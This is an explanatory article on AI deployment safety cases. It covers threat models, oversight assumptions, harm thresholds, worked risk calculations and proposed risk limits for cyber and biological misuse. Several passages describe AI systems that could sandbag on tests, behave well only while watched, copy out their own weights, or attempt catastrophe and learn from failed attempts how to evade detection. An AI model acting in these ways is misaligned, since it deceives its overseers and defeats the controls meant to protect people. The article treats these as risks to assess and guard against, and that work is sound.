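# Threat models, default oversight and harm thresholds in AI deployment safety cases

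## What a deployment safety case is and what it must state first

A deployment safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular AI system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. The developer writes it before releasing the system, a reviewer looks for faults in it, and a board or regulator decides whether to allow the release. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military equipment for decades, but AI researchers took up the method in earnest only around 2024. That year AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, began a research programme on safety cases. It used the definition in the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which describes a safety case as an argument, backed by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a given application and environment.

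The closing words of that definition matter because an AI system's safety can depend on whether trained staff read its output and whether its users are ordinary customers or skilled attackers. The developer therefore has to settle three things before arguing that the system is safe. The first is the threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm, with which means and access, by what route, and to what result. The second is the default oversight, which is the human review, monitoring and access limits that the developer assumes are already operating. The third is the harm threshold, which is the severity at which the safety case must rule an outcome out. Two developers with identical test results could reach opposite conclusions if they settled these three things differently.

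### Origins in nuclear power, defence and aviation

Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed the use of safety cases in six British industries and traced it to the Windscale fire of 1957. After the fire, the Nuclear Installations Act 1959 introduced licences for nuclear installations and, with them, the requirement for a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal use to 1965, when the Act was revised. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and in 1996 the Ministry of Defence made them an essential part of buying equipment. Under the older approach, regulators wrote detailed technical rules, and a manufacturer showed that its product was safe by obeying them. With safety cases, the regulator sets a goal and the manufacturer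 must show that it has met it, using whatever argument suits the technology.

Papers on AI often cite aviation as a precedent for safety cases, but it is a mixed one. Providers of air traffic services use safety cases to win regulatory approval, but aircraft certification, a field with extremely low accident rates, does not require them. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted the method because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit.

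A safety case can also be badly flawed. The Royal Air Force (RAF) lost a Nimrod aircraft and 14 service personnel over Afghanistan in 2006, and an independent review by Charles Haddon-Cave strongly criticised the aircraft's safety case. *Safety cases*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's current guide for inspectors, reprints his list of failings. Operators at the RAF's Kinloss base did not know that the original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at the contractor BAE Systems, gave full access to it. Haddon-Cave also objected to writing safety cases to argue that an aircraft is safe rather than to examine why it might not be.

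Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases concern systems that engineers built to precise specifications, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it. This makes safety cases harder to write for AI, so AI safety cases are still more of an ambition than a settled practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

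### Frameworks, system cards and checklists

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for assessing and reducing risk from all its frontier systems, meaning its most capable general-purpose systems. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and most risk management of this kind remains voluntary, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A safety case covers a single system. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that it must do more than show that the developer followed its framework. Frameworks commonly set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards, and a developer might show that a new model stays below all of them. The safety case must still explain why a model below those thresholds poses no unacceptable risk. Otherwise, a mistake in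 setting a threshold would affect every release.

A system card is the public report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards that a developer issues at release. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) describes how a lab may publish a safety case, invite outside auditors to check its claims, and then release the model with a system card that contains the assessments. Tang complains that no outsider can currently confirm that the system the auditors examined is the one the public is using. Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably already contain an implicit safety argument, and the point of a safety case is to make the steps from test result to conclusion explicit.

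A checklist also differs from a safety case in that it records what the developer did rather than what the developer achieved. A company could complete every item on a list of good practices and still release a dangerous system if the people who wrote the list had a weaker system in mind.

### The four components

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope is the range of conditions under which the case holds. It includes a specification of the system and its safeguards, the deployment setting (the users, tools, data, permissions and organisations the system interacts with), the later changes the case covers, and any time limit. The objectives define "safe enough". Arguments break an objective down into smaller claims that together imply it, and evidence, such as test results, expert judgement or records of procedures, supports those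 claims. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers should treat the system as unsafe until they have a convincing argument that it is safe.

Threats and the harm threshold belong in the objectives, because together they define the outcome that the developer promises to avoid. Default oversight belongs in the scope. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar division in its six-step method. Developers first turn the vague promise of "no catastrophe" into concrete threats, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving the server, then justify their assumptions about the deployment setting.

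A careful scope separates the safeguards that the argument relies on from those it doesn't, but Buhl and colleagues put them all there together. In their illustrative sketch, an AI assistant monitors users' activity and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. This monitor is part of the background if the developer argues that the model is too weak to do serious damage. But if the developer argues that the monitor keeps the risk down, it becomes an added safeguard, a measure credited with reducing risk below what default oversight leaves, and the developer must give the reviewer evidence that it works.

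### What each statement contains

The table lists what a complete version of each statement includes, with an invented example. In the example, a developer wants to sell business customers a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own. The figures are only illustrative.

| Statement | Item | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Actor | A customer's employee with moderate hacking skill |
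| | Access | An ordinary account; the agent can run code and reach the internet |
| | Route | The agent finds and exploits a flaw in a water company's control software |
| | Exclusions | Theft of the model's weights, which a separate security assessment covers |
| Default oversight | Activity under watch | Requests, replies and every command the agent runs |
| | Watcher | An automated classifier, then an on-call team |
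| | Share | All commands; staff also read 1% of sessions |
| | Response to an alarm | The session stops at once and staff review it within an hour |
| Severity | Unit | Economic damage in dollars |
| | Amount | $1 billion or more from one event |
| | Period | Six months from release |
| | Causal test | The damage would have been unlikely without the agent |
| | Risk limit | 1 in 10,000 over the six months |

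The actor need not be a person, since Clymer and colleagues count harm from human misuse, from AI systems acting autonomously, and from the two in combination. Exclusions are easy to leave out, yet without them a reviewer can hardly judge whether a list of threats is complete enough. An earlier Anthropic policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, required a compelling case that the threats and the routes open to an attacker "have been sufficiently mapped out". Buhl and colleagues note that a developer who rules out a use, such as medical diagnosis, may also have to explain how it will prevent that use.

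The monitoring assistant in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is a useful test of the checklist's oversight items. The sketch describes what the assistant watches and whom it alerts, but not what share of activity it covers or what the staff member does next. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 cover the response to an alarm more fully, although they concern training, not deployment. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that priority alarms carry a deadline and that the training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges one in time.

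Severity has more parts than the other statements because an amount of harm means little on its own. The risk limit is the highest probability of an outcome above the harm threshold that the developer or regulator will tolerate over a stated period. Clymer and colleagues give the example of 0.1% over the deployment window, which is the period the safety case covers. The window's length matters because a developer that ran the full 0.1% risk in each of four successive three-month windows would run a risk of nearly 0.4% over the year. Buhl and colleagues avoid this problem by stating their example limit per year (one in ten million, for an event with at least 1,000 deaths), but they do not define what counts as the system causing the event.

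Clymer and colleagues say that an AI system causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe happens and would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of that system, or of one that originates from it, which would seem to cover stolen copies. Read literally, this means that a developer's system did not cause a catastrophe if an attacker could have used a rival's model to the same effect, since the catastrophe was likely anyway. A complete statement therefore also includes the comparison baseline against which the developer measures added risk, which is either the world without the system or the world with only rival systems. This baseline differs from default oversight, although people sometimes use the word "baseline" for both.

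### Four kinds of argument, and what each asks of oversight

With the three statements in place, the developer can argue that the harm will not occur. Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with ample computing power, so the argument holds without any oversight.
- **Control:** the system might cause the harm if it had free rein, but existing measures prevent it, so the argument is only as good as those measures.
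- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend, which makes oversight less central, though a system that behaves well only while someone is watching would defeat the argument.
- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system safe, so AI takes over part of the oversight and the developer must first show that the advisers deserve trust.

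Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments roughly in order as models grow more powerful. In 2024 AISI wrote that capability tests sufficed for severe risks such as irreversible loss of human control, because existing models lacked the necessary abilities. By 2025 this no longer held for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models that year with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. A developer in that position can no longer base its safety case on the model's inability to cause harm, so its account of oversight becomes a premise of the argument rather than background information. Test results have also become harder to interpret, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

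### Who writes it, who decides, and when it lapses

In the nuclear industry, the organisation with the legal duty to keep a site safe, called the dutyholder, both writes and owns the safety case, according to ONR's *nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). Outside consultants may do some of the work, but the dutyholder remains responsible. Buhl and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which the developer writes the case, an internal team or a third party reviews it, and the company's leadership or a regulator decides. A regulator may both review and decide.

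In OpenAI's procedure for training runs, as 卜 describes it, a member of another team looks for gaps in the safety case, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report that the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. All these people work for the company, so the procedure relies heavily on the auditors, who are supposed to get enough access to check the case themselves.

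A safety case lapses when its deployment window ends, and Clymer and colleagues would then require a reassessment. It can also lapse sooner, and Buhl and colleagues call for an update when the developer changes the system or widens access beyond the stated scope, or when a new jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) undermines one of the claims. Their sketch also allows a margin for improvement after release, and the developer must prepare a new case once the model's improvement exceeds that margin. ONR expects nuclear operators to keep their safety cases up to date and to review them in full at least every ten years, unless they can justify a longer gap. Few AI developers could promise similar stability, and companies that build on someone else's model are even less able to. Lee and colleagues observe that the supplier may update such a model without notice, so the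 safety case could lapse without its owner knowing.

There are four main positions on how to fill in the three statements. The first is that a developer or regulator should set a numerical limit on risk in advance and require evidence that the system stays within it. Supporters of the second would limit what the model can do, or how often attackers succeed against its safeguards, arguing that both are easier to measure than risk itself. The third, which is looser, is to choose a few priority threats and give a reasoned judgement about each, without committing to a number. Fourth, safety engineers such as Feakins and colleagues would begin with the whole system and its hazards, and build the safety case from the start of development until the system is retired.

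## What goes wrong when threats, oversight or severity are left unstated

All four positions require the developer to specify the threats, the oversight and the severity of harm, though they differ on how. A small calculation shows how much the verdict can depend on each of the three, even when the AI system stays the same.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to use a coding agent on its own software, with all numbers here invented. The agent does 1,000,000 tasks a year, and one in 100,000, or ten a year, contains a seriously harmful action, such as deleting backups or opening a hole in the company's network. Human reviewers read the agent's work before it takes effect and catch 99% of the harmful actions they see, so on average 0.1 a year get through. One missed action in 1,000 causes $1 billion of damage.

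The expected rate of billion-dollar accidents is therefore 0.1 × 1/1,000 = 0.0001 a year, or 0.01%. (At rates this low, the expected number of accidents in a year is practically the same as the probability of having one.) The company's risk limit is ten times higher, at 0.1% a year, so the safety case passes. The table shows what happens to that result when one of the three statements changes and the agent stays the same.

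| Change | Working | Rate per year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: reviewers see every task | 0.1 missed actions × 1/1,000 | 0.01% | Passes |
| Reviewers see only half the tasks | (5 unseen + 0.05 seen but missed) × 1/1,000 | About 0.5% | Fails |
| The harm threshold drops to $10 million, which 1 missed action in 10 reaches | 0.1 missed actions × 1/10 | 1% | Fails |
| The threshold returns to $1 billion, but outside misuse adds 0.2% | 0.01% + 0.2% | 0.21% | Fails |

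Reviewing half as many tasks multiplies the risk by about fifty, because nearly all the missed harmful actions now come from tasks that nobody read. More skilled reviewers would hardly help, since the rate would still be 0.5% if they caught every harmful action they saw. To stay within the limit, they have to read about 91% of tasks, assuming that harmful actions are equally common in read and unread tasks. A safety case that mentions only the 99% catch rate leaves out the share of tasks reviewed, which determines whether the risk stays within the limit.

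Lowering the harm threshold raises the rate a hundredfold, even with full review. Neither threshold is the correct one, and a company might reasonably accept a 1% annual chance of losing $10 million. But a limit of 0.1% is hard to interpret without knowing the size of loss it applies to.

The risk of outside misuse, say by someone with a stolen login, exceeds the limit on its own, so catching more of the agent's own mistakes could not bring the total under it. Threats that are each within the limit can also exceed it together. Two threats at 0.08% a year each add up to 0.16%, which is over the 0.1% limit. Process engineers face a similar choice when several faults could lead to the same accident. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) compares assessing one such fault with assessing all of them. Where one limit covers the whole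 accident, it makes more sense to count them all. A developer who applies the 0.1% limit to each threat separately is allowing much more total risk and needs to say so.

### Counting the same review twice

The result also depends on how the company measured its rate of one harmful action in 100,000 tasks. If it counted harmful actions in the agent's raw output, it can reasonably subtract the 99% that reviewers catch. But if it counted the harmful actions that reached the live software during a pilot with reviewers already at work, the ten actions a year are the ones the reviewers missed. Applying the 99% again would count the same review twice. The true rate would be 10 × 1/1,000, or 1% a year, which is a hundred times the figure in the safety case and ten times the limit.

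An outside reader can't detect this mistake from the final figure unless the developer has stated what oversight was operating during the measurement. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar disclosure in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. They say the developer should state whether the version it tested had its full safeguards or a reduced set. They warn that publishing only the results of a safeguarded model makes it look less dangerous than it would be once somebody found a jailbreak. Crediting the safeguards a second time in the safety case would understate the danger further.

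Older industries make the same mistake. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, operators of similar sites sent the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, their studies of how likely a storage tank was to overflow. The studies used layers of protection analysis, which has the same form as the worked example. The analyst estimates how often something goes wrong, then multiplies by the chance that each layer of protection fails. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) covered 15 of these studies, seven of them in detail.

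One company in Chambers and colleagues' sample received kerosene and ethanol by ship. It cut its estimate of how often excess fuel would cause trouble tenfold because an operator watches each transfer, then seems to have credited operators watching the gauges again as a layer of protection. It also counted its small workforce twice, multiplying by 0.1 for the chance that anyone would be near the fire and by another 0.1 for the chance of a death. The company concluded that its existing protection met its target, but Chambers and colleagues thought its estimated accident frequency was too low and wanted a detailed check. They worked from the documents alone and admit that some of their criticisms may be mistaken, because the documents were open to interpretation.

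### Why the same test results support opposite verdicts

A test score shows what a model did under test conditions, but whether it is alarming depends on the threat. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) therefore requires an explanation of why a model that reaches a given capability threshold makes a particular threat more likely. One threshold it suggests is the ability, starting from inside a network, to write malicious code and spread through the network with a high probability of evading standard security software. A model that just reached this threshold would seriously endanger a company with standard defences. It might be much less dangerous if the company had better detection, or if the attacker could not get into the network in the first place.

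OpenAI concluded from biology tests of o3, a model it released in April 2025, that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and so still short of its threshold for high risk. According to *new website analyzing ai companies model evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on three of the four tests, and OpenAI considered the other one nearly too easy to be informative. The post takes these scores as a sign that o3 did have dangerous abilities, or at least as no evidence that it lacked them. The two sides agree about the scores but seem to disagree about how much help to a novice is too much, and OpenAI did not say what result would have changed its conclusion.

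The choice of comparison can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores with those of earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, redrew the chart with human experts' scores added. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had answered a harder version of one test. Readers of the original chart would have seen modest progress over earlier models, but not that the model appeared to be at or above expert level.

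Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, complains that companies publish strong results on dangerous tasks, usually without explaining why those results indicate safety. This does not show that the models were dangerous. A company may have had a good reason for judging its model safe, such as a step in building a weapon that the tests did not cover, but outsiders cannot assess a reason it does not publish.

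### Claims that cannot fail and thresholds that move

Suppose the company in the worked example had written only that its agent "poses no unacceptable risk under appropriate human oversight". It could defend that claim after a $10 million accident by saying it had larger losses in mind, and after a billion-dollar accident on a task nobody had read by saying the oversight had not been appropriate. No accident could prove the claim wrong, so a board or regulator would learn almost nothing from it.

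In their standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say what evidence would have overturned their conclusions. Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none of the three described such evidence concretely. The reports predate the standard, but they were among the most detailed of their time, so general carelessness probably doesn't explain the omission.

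A vague statement of severity also lets the developer move the threshold after seeing the results. In the worked example, a company that first calculated a 1% chance of losing $10 million could decide that only billion-dollar losses count and report 0.01% instead. Both figures are correct, so a reader who saw only the second would have no reason to suspect the change. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers register their interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In their model wording, a fictional developer gives government institutes in Britain and the United States a list of five conditions before testing. One condition is that testers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. If three of the five hold, the risk rating goes up. The developer may change its interpretation later but must acknowledge the change.

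Sometimes the developer and the reviewer judge different claims without realizing it. Many of the fuel-tank studies used a target of one in a million a year for "all risks", and Chambers and colleagues could not tell what that meant. In the study of the kerosene and ethanol site, it was unclear whether the target covered everything that might kill a worker there or only the danger from a single tank. An inspector who assumed it covered the whole site would be checking a much stricter claim than an operator who had one tank in mind, and the two might not notice for some time. None of the 15 studies described how the analysts had found the faults they listed, so nobody could tell whether the lists were complete. Buhl and colleagues say one benefit of an explicit argument is that people who disagree can see which assumption or piece of evidence they disagree about.

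A safety case can also stop being valid without anyone noticing. Suppose the coding agent's workload doubles to 2,000,000 tasks a year while the number of reviewers stays the same. The reviewers now see half the tasks, harmful actions rise to 20 a year, and the rate of billion-dollar accidents reaches about 1%. Nobody has changed the model or decided to reduce oversight, so the company has no obvious reason to reopen the case. Feakins and colleagues want developers to keep reviewing a system's capabilities after deployment, but the people around the system may change just as much. Buhl and colleagues want the developer to keep measuring whatever the argument relies on, for example by comparing a safeguard's actual success rate with the rate in the safety case. Here that would include the share of tasks that reviewers read, which the company can check only if someone recorded the intended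 share.

### False precision and narrowed attention

Explicit statements can also mislead, because a number can look more solid than the reasoning behind it. Nobody has good data on how often a coding agent's mistake leads to a billion-dollar loss, so a real company's figure of 1 in 1,000 would be largely a guess. A board that read the resulting "0.01% a year" might still take it for a measurement. If the true figure were 1 in 50, the rate with full review would be 0.2% a year and the case would fail.

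*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) compares putting a number on confidence in a safety case to working out a figure such as 95% in a weather forecast. The number depends on every claim, argument and piece of evidence in the case. Someone writing a safety case about a rare disaster cannot check it against thousands of past outcomes, as a weather forecaster can. In the fuel-tank studies, for example, the most common fault was copying figures from the tables of a published standard with little justification, although the tables offered only suggested ranges. Only one of the 15 studies tested how far its conclusion depended on an uncertain number.

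Written lists can also narrow a reader's attention. Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches, usually with one branch for "all other" causes. Russo and Kolzow report in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) that when experimenters remove some of the branches, people do not move the full probability of the missing causes to "all other", partly because causes that are not shown come to mind less easily. A reviewer of a safety case that names two threats may therefore underestimate the threats it leaves out.

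Leaving the statements out does not avoid either problem, though both are good reasons to distrust a bare number or a short list. A company that approves the agent without mentioning review coverage is still relying on some level of coverage, and nobody can check it. A developer that trusts its test results has likewise assumed that the model rarely sandbags, meaning that it rarely underperforms on tests deliberately, even if the developer doesn't say so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer's framework only 10% for setting out the assumptions behind its assurance processes, and suggested that it state, for instance, how often it expects the model to sandbag.

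A fairly simple remedy for false precision is to report how wrong a number could be before the verdict changes. The company could say that, with full review, its safety case holds as long as no more than 1 missed action in 100 causes $1 billion of damage. A board can discuss whether that is plausible without assuming that anyone knows the true figure.

Narrowed attention is harder to correct. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposed method for building safety cases, calls for a systematic and documented search for doubts about the argument, and describes a "countercase", a full argument that the system's main safety claim is false. It says outside reviewers help guard against confirmation bias but are typically involved only occasionally, mostly near the end. The people searching for doubts may have the same blind spots as the people who wrote the list of threats. A written list at least lets an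 outsider point out a missing threat and ask the developer to add its risk to the total.

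## The case for a numerical limit on risk set in advance

Anyone who releases a powerful AI system accepts some chance that it will contribute to a disaster. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a release that raises the chance of somebody acquiring a biological weapon by 0.01%. If the company never writes that figure down, nobody can ask whether it is too high. Supporters of a numerical limit conclude that a claim of safety is meaningful only if the developer has already stated which outcome it is guarding against and the highest probability of that outcome it will accept.

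The limit has to come before the evidence because a company that has paid to train a model has strong reasons to find the estimated risk acceptable, whatever the estimate is. A numerical limit also puts different dangers in the same units. A company that counts expected deaths from both cyberattacks and biological weapons can see whether it is spending its safety budget on the smaller problem. Like safety cases in general, a limit leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer.

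Few AI developers set a numerical limit on risk in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because its framework refers to "severe harm" without defining it, and noted that the company must be operating with some tolerance anyway. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers mostly use capability thresholds in place of the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, by contrast, the regulator limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour.

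### From a proposed release to a probability

Clymer and colleagues offer the fullest account of how an AI developer could produce a figure to compare with such a limit. Their method has six steps:

1. Describe the proposed release and everything it includes: the AI models, other software, staff and procedures.
2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes.
3. Justify the assumptions about the deployment setting.
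4. Divide the whole into subsystems small enough to analyse, such as one agent and the model that monitors it.
5. Estimate the chance that a subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome on its own.
6. Estimate the chance that several subsystems cause one together.

The second step breaks "no catastrophe" down into events specific enough to test. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as large-scale devastation of a specified severity, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and their causal test excludes any that was likely to happen anyway. The developer divides one of the specific events, the loss of the model's weights, into two cases. The AI system might copy the weights out itself, or outsiders might steal them without its help. In later steps the developer estimates the probability of the events on this list, so the total leaves out any event the developer overlooked.

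The third step covers claims that do not depend on how the AI behaves. One is that outsiders cannot steal the weights, which depends on their skill and the company's security. Independent auditors could test this by trying to break in. Another is that business customers who may retrain the model will obey the terms of service. These assumptions can decide the result on their own, as outside misuse did for the coding agent. If thieves had a 1% chance of obtaining the weights and then a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk from theft alone would be 0.2%, above the example limit of 0.1%.

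For the fifth step, they consider an AI system that might try to cause a catastrophe, and a developer that withdraws all its systems as soon as it catches a clear attempt. The risk is the chance that a competent attempt happens at all, multiplied by the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches one. If attempts are independent, the second chance is

P(success) / [P(success) + P(caught)].

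Suppose, using invented figures, that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 49% chance of detection, and otherwise fails unnoticed. The chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one is then 2%. If the chance of any attempt during the window is 4%, the risk is 0.08%, just within the limit. But an AI system that fails unnoticed may learn something about the safeguards. If this raised its success rate to 2%, the risk would be about 0.16% and the safety case would fail. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest letting the system make some practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

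They recommend setting out the whole argument as a diagram of claims and then, optionally, assigning each claim a probability and combining the probabilities, as analysts have done for some NASA spacecraft. But a developer that has to show the risk is below 0.1% probably needs those probabilities.

### Why 0.1% and one in ten million are hard to compare

Buhl and colleagues use a far stricter example, as the table shows. Both figures are illustrative, and neither group bases its number on a judgement about what society should tolerate.

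| | Clymer and colleagues | Buhl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Example limit | 0.1% | 0.00001% (one in ten million) |
| Period | The deployment window, of no fixed length | One year |
| Severity | For example, billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths | One event with at least 1,000 deaths |
| What the limit covers | All the AI systems in the proposed release, with the software and staff around them | One AI system |

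If the deployment window is a year, the first limit is 10,000 times looser than the second. If the window is a week and the developer renews the deployment all year, the annual risk could reach about 5%. If the window is ten years, the risk averages about 0.01% a year. The two limits also cover harms of different severity. Accidents and attacks that cost billions of dollars are more common than single events that kill 1,000 people, so a limit has to be looser if it covers both, and also if it covers many systems instead of one.

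These differences probably do not explain the whole gap. A 0.1% risk spread evenly over the window would equal one in ten million a year only if the window lasted 10,000 years. Practice in other industries is closer to the stricter figure. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million a year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in a hundred billion a year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The stricter AI figure falls within that range, but the range is too wide to give an AI regulator a single standard to copy.

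Readers can misjudge a risk limit if they overlook how many hazards it covers. For example, American regulators of rocket launches used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total risk allowed rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, although the new limit looks more than three times as permissive.

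Clymer and colleagues advise regulators to tolerate much lower probabilities for worse outcomes, which for AI might range from tens of deaths to humanity losing all control over its future. The Dutch nuclear industry has a formula that limits the probability of an accident with 10 × N deaths to 10⁻⁵/N² a year, which is one in 100,000 for ten deaths and one in a billion for 1,000. A hundredfold increase in deaths makes the limit 10,000 times stricter, so the formula treats one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total deaths.

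### Three bands of risk

Many industries set two risk thresholds. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

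The middle band gives a developer a reason to keep improving a system that already meets the minimum. If an AI company in this band could halve its risk by hiring more reviewers, it would have to hire them or show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Critics say the principle is vague and that it can make firms too cautious and discourage innovation.

Koessler and colleagues favor a numerical limit, which they call a risk threshold, but would not yet use it to decide whether a company may release a model. They recommend that companies first set the limit, then use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those. To choose these thresholds, a company maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm and looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. It can also compare risk estimates with the limit directly,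 but an estimate above the limit might lead to further tests or a report to the board instead of an automatic ban. Ideally a regulator would set the limit, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

### Expected harm from cyberattacks

In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried to carry out much of this programme in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They wanted a common minimum standard because companies' thresholds differ so much that an outsider can hardly compare them. In April, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the company's threshold for cyberattacks and triggered its safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better on the same test but triggered no formal rule, because Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks.

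For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks a year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm each success causes. They calculate this for a set of scenarios, both with AI and without any AI, including rival models. The difference is the harm that AI adds.

Their cyber model starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack, from simple phishing to attacks on critical infrastructure. One type is ransomware against large companies. Without AI, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, at $4 million each, which comes to $100 billion. They then assume that AI adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed:

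5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

The 60% comes from an indicator, a test score that stands in for a quantity nobody can observe directly. In the test, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. The formula applies this success rate only to the extra attacks. If existing attackers also used the model and succeeded 60% of the time, ransomware of this type would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

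Across all ten types, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it online. Anterola and colleagues then adjust this total for other forms of release:

| Who can use the model | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights free to download | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through online access | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through online access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
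| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

The analysis uses $1 billion a year as its reference line, a figure taken from a California law that applies it to a single incident. Safeguards would have to cut the public's effective access to about 1.5% of the unrestricted level to get below that line. An auditor could use the 1.5% figure as a target when examining how often a company's identity checks and monitoring fail.

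The estimates are weak, as Anterola and colleagues admit. They chose figures for the ten types of attack that would add up to $500 billion, and they guessed the multipliers for each form of release. They also left out any benefit from defenders using AI. Multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack gives a success rate of only 8.4%, compared with the estimate of 60%.

A bigger difficulty is that the total barely depends on the test. Phishing and other common crimes account for about 73% of it, and the test does not measure how useful a model is for them. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, about fifty times the reference line. The total also counts a million thefts of $10,000 the same as one $10 billion disaster. That may be reasonable for measuring the cost of crime, but a safety case about catastrophes needs the probability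 of a single large event.

Under the minimum standard they propose, a model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the whole simulated attack is distinguishable from zero, given a fixed computing budget and a number of trials announced beforehand. They chose this point because no model had completed the attack before 2026. The standard does not use the dollar figures, and they say it would stand even if those estimates changed. They express it through a confidence interval so that one lucky run would not trigger it. But the lower end of the type of interval they chose (Clopper–Pearson) is above zero after a single success, so one lucky run would still be enough. In effect, the standard is a capability threshold, and the expected-harm model mainly explains why crossing it matters.

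### Biological weapons and automated AI research

The same method produces no usable threshold for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of completing each one. Help with planning has a limited effect while the practical stages remain difficult. Raising the chance of success at the planning stage from 50% to 100%, for instance, only doubles the overall chance. Some stages can be completed in more than one way, and two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance of completing the stage. A model that includes only one route would underestimate the risk.

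Nobody has data to put into the formula. Investigators have records of many cyberattacks but of almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so they cannot check estimates of how often people attempt such attacks, how often they succeed or how many people would die. Anterola and colleagues can only describe a possible future threshold, based on structured expert estimates that do not exist yet. It would require stronger safeguards when those estimates showed that AI had raised the chance of a successful attack by a factor fixed in advance, perhaps two, with the increase coming from the practical stages.

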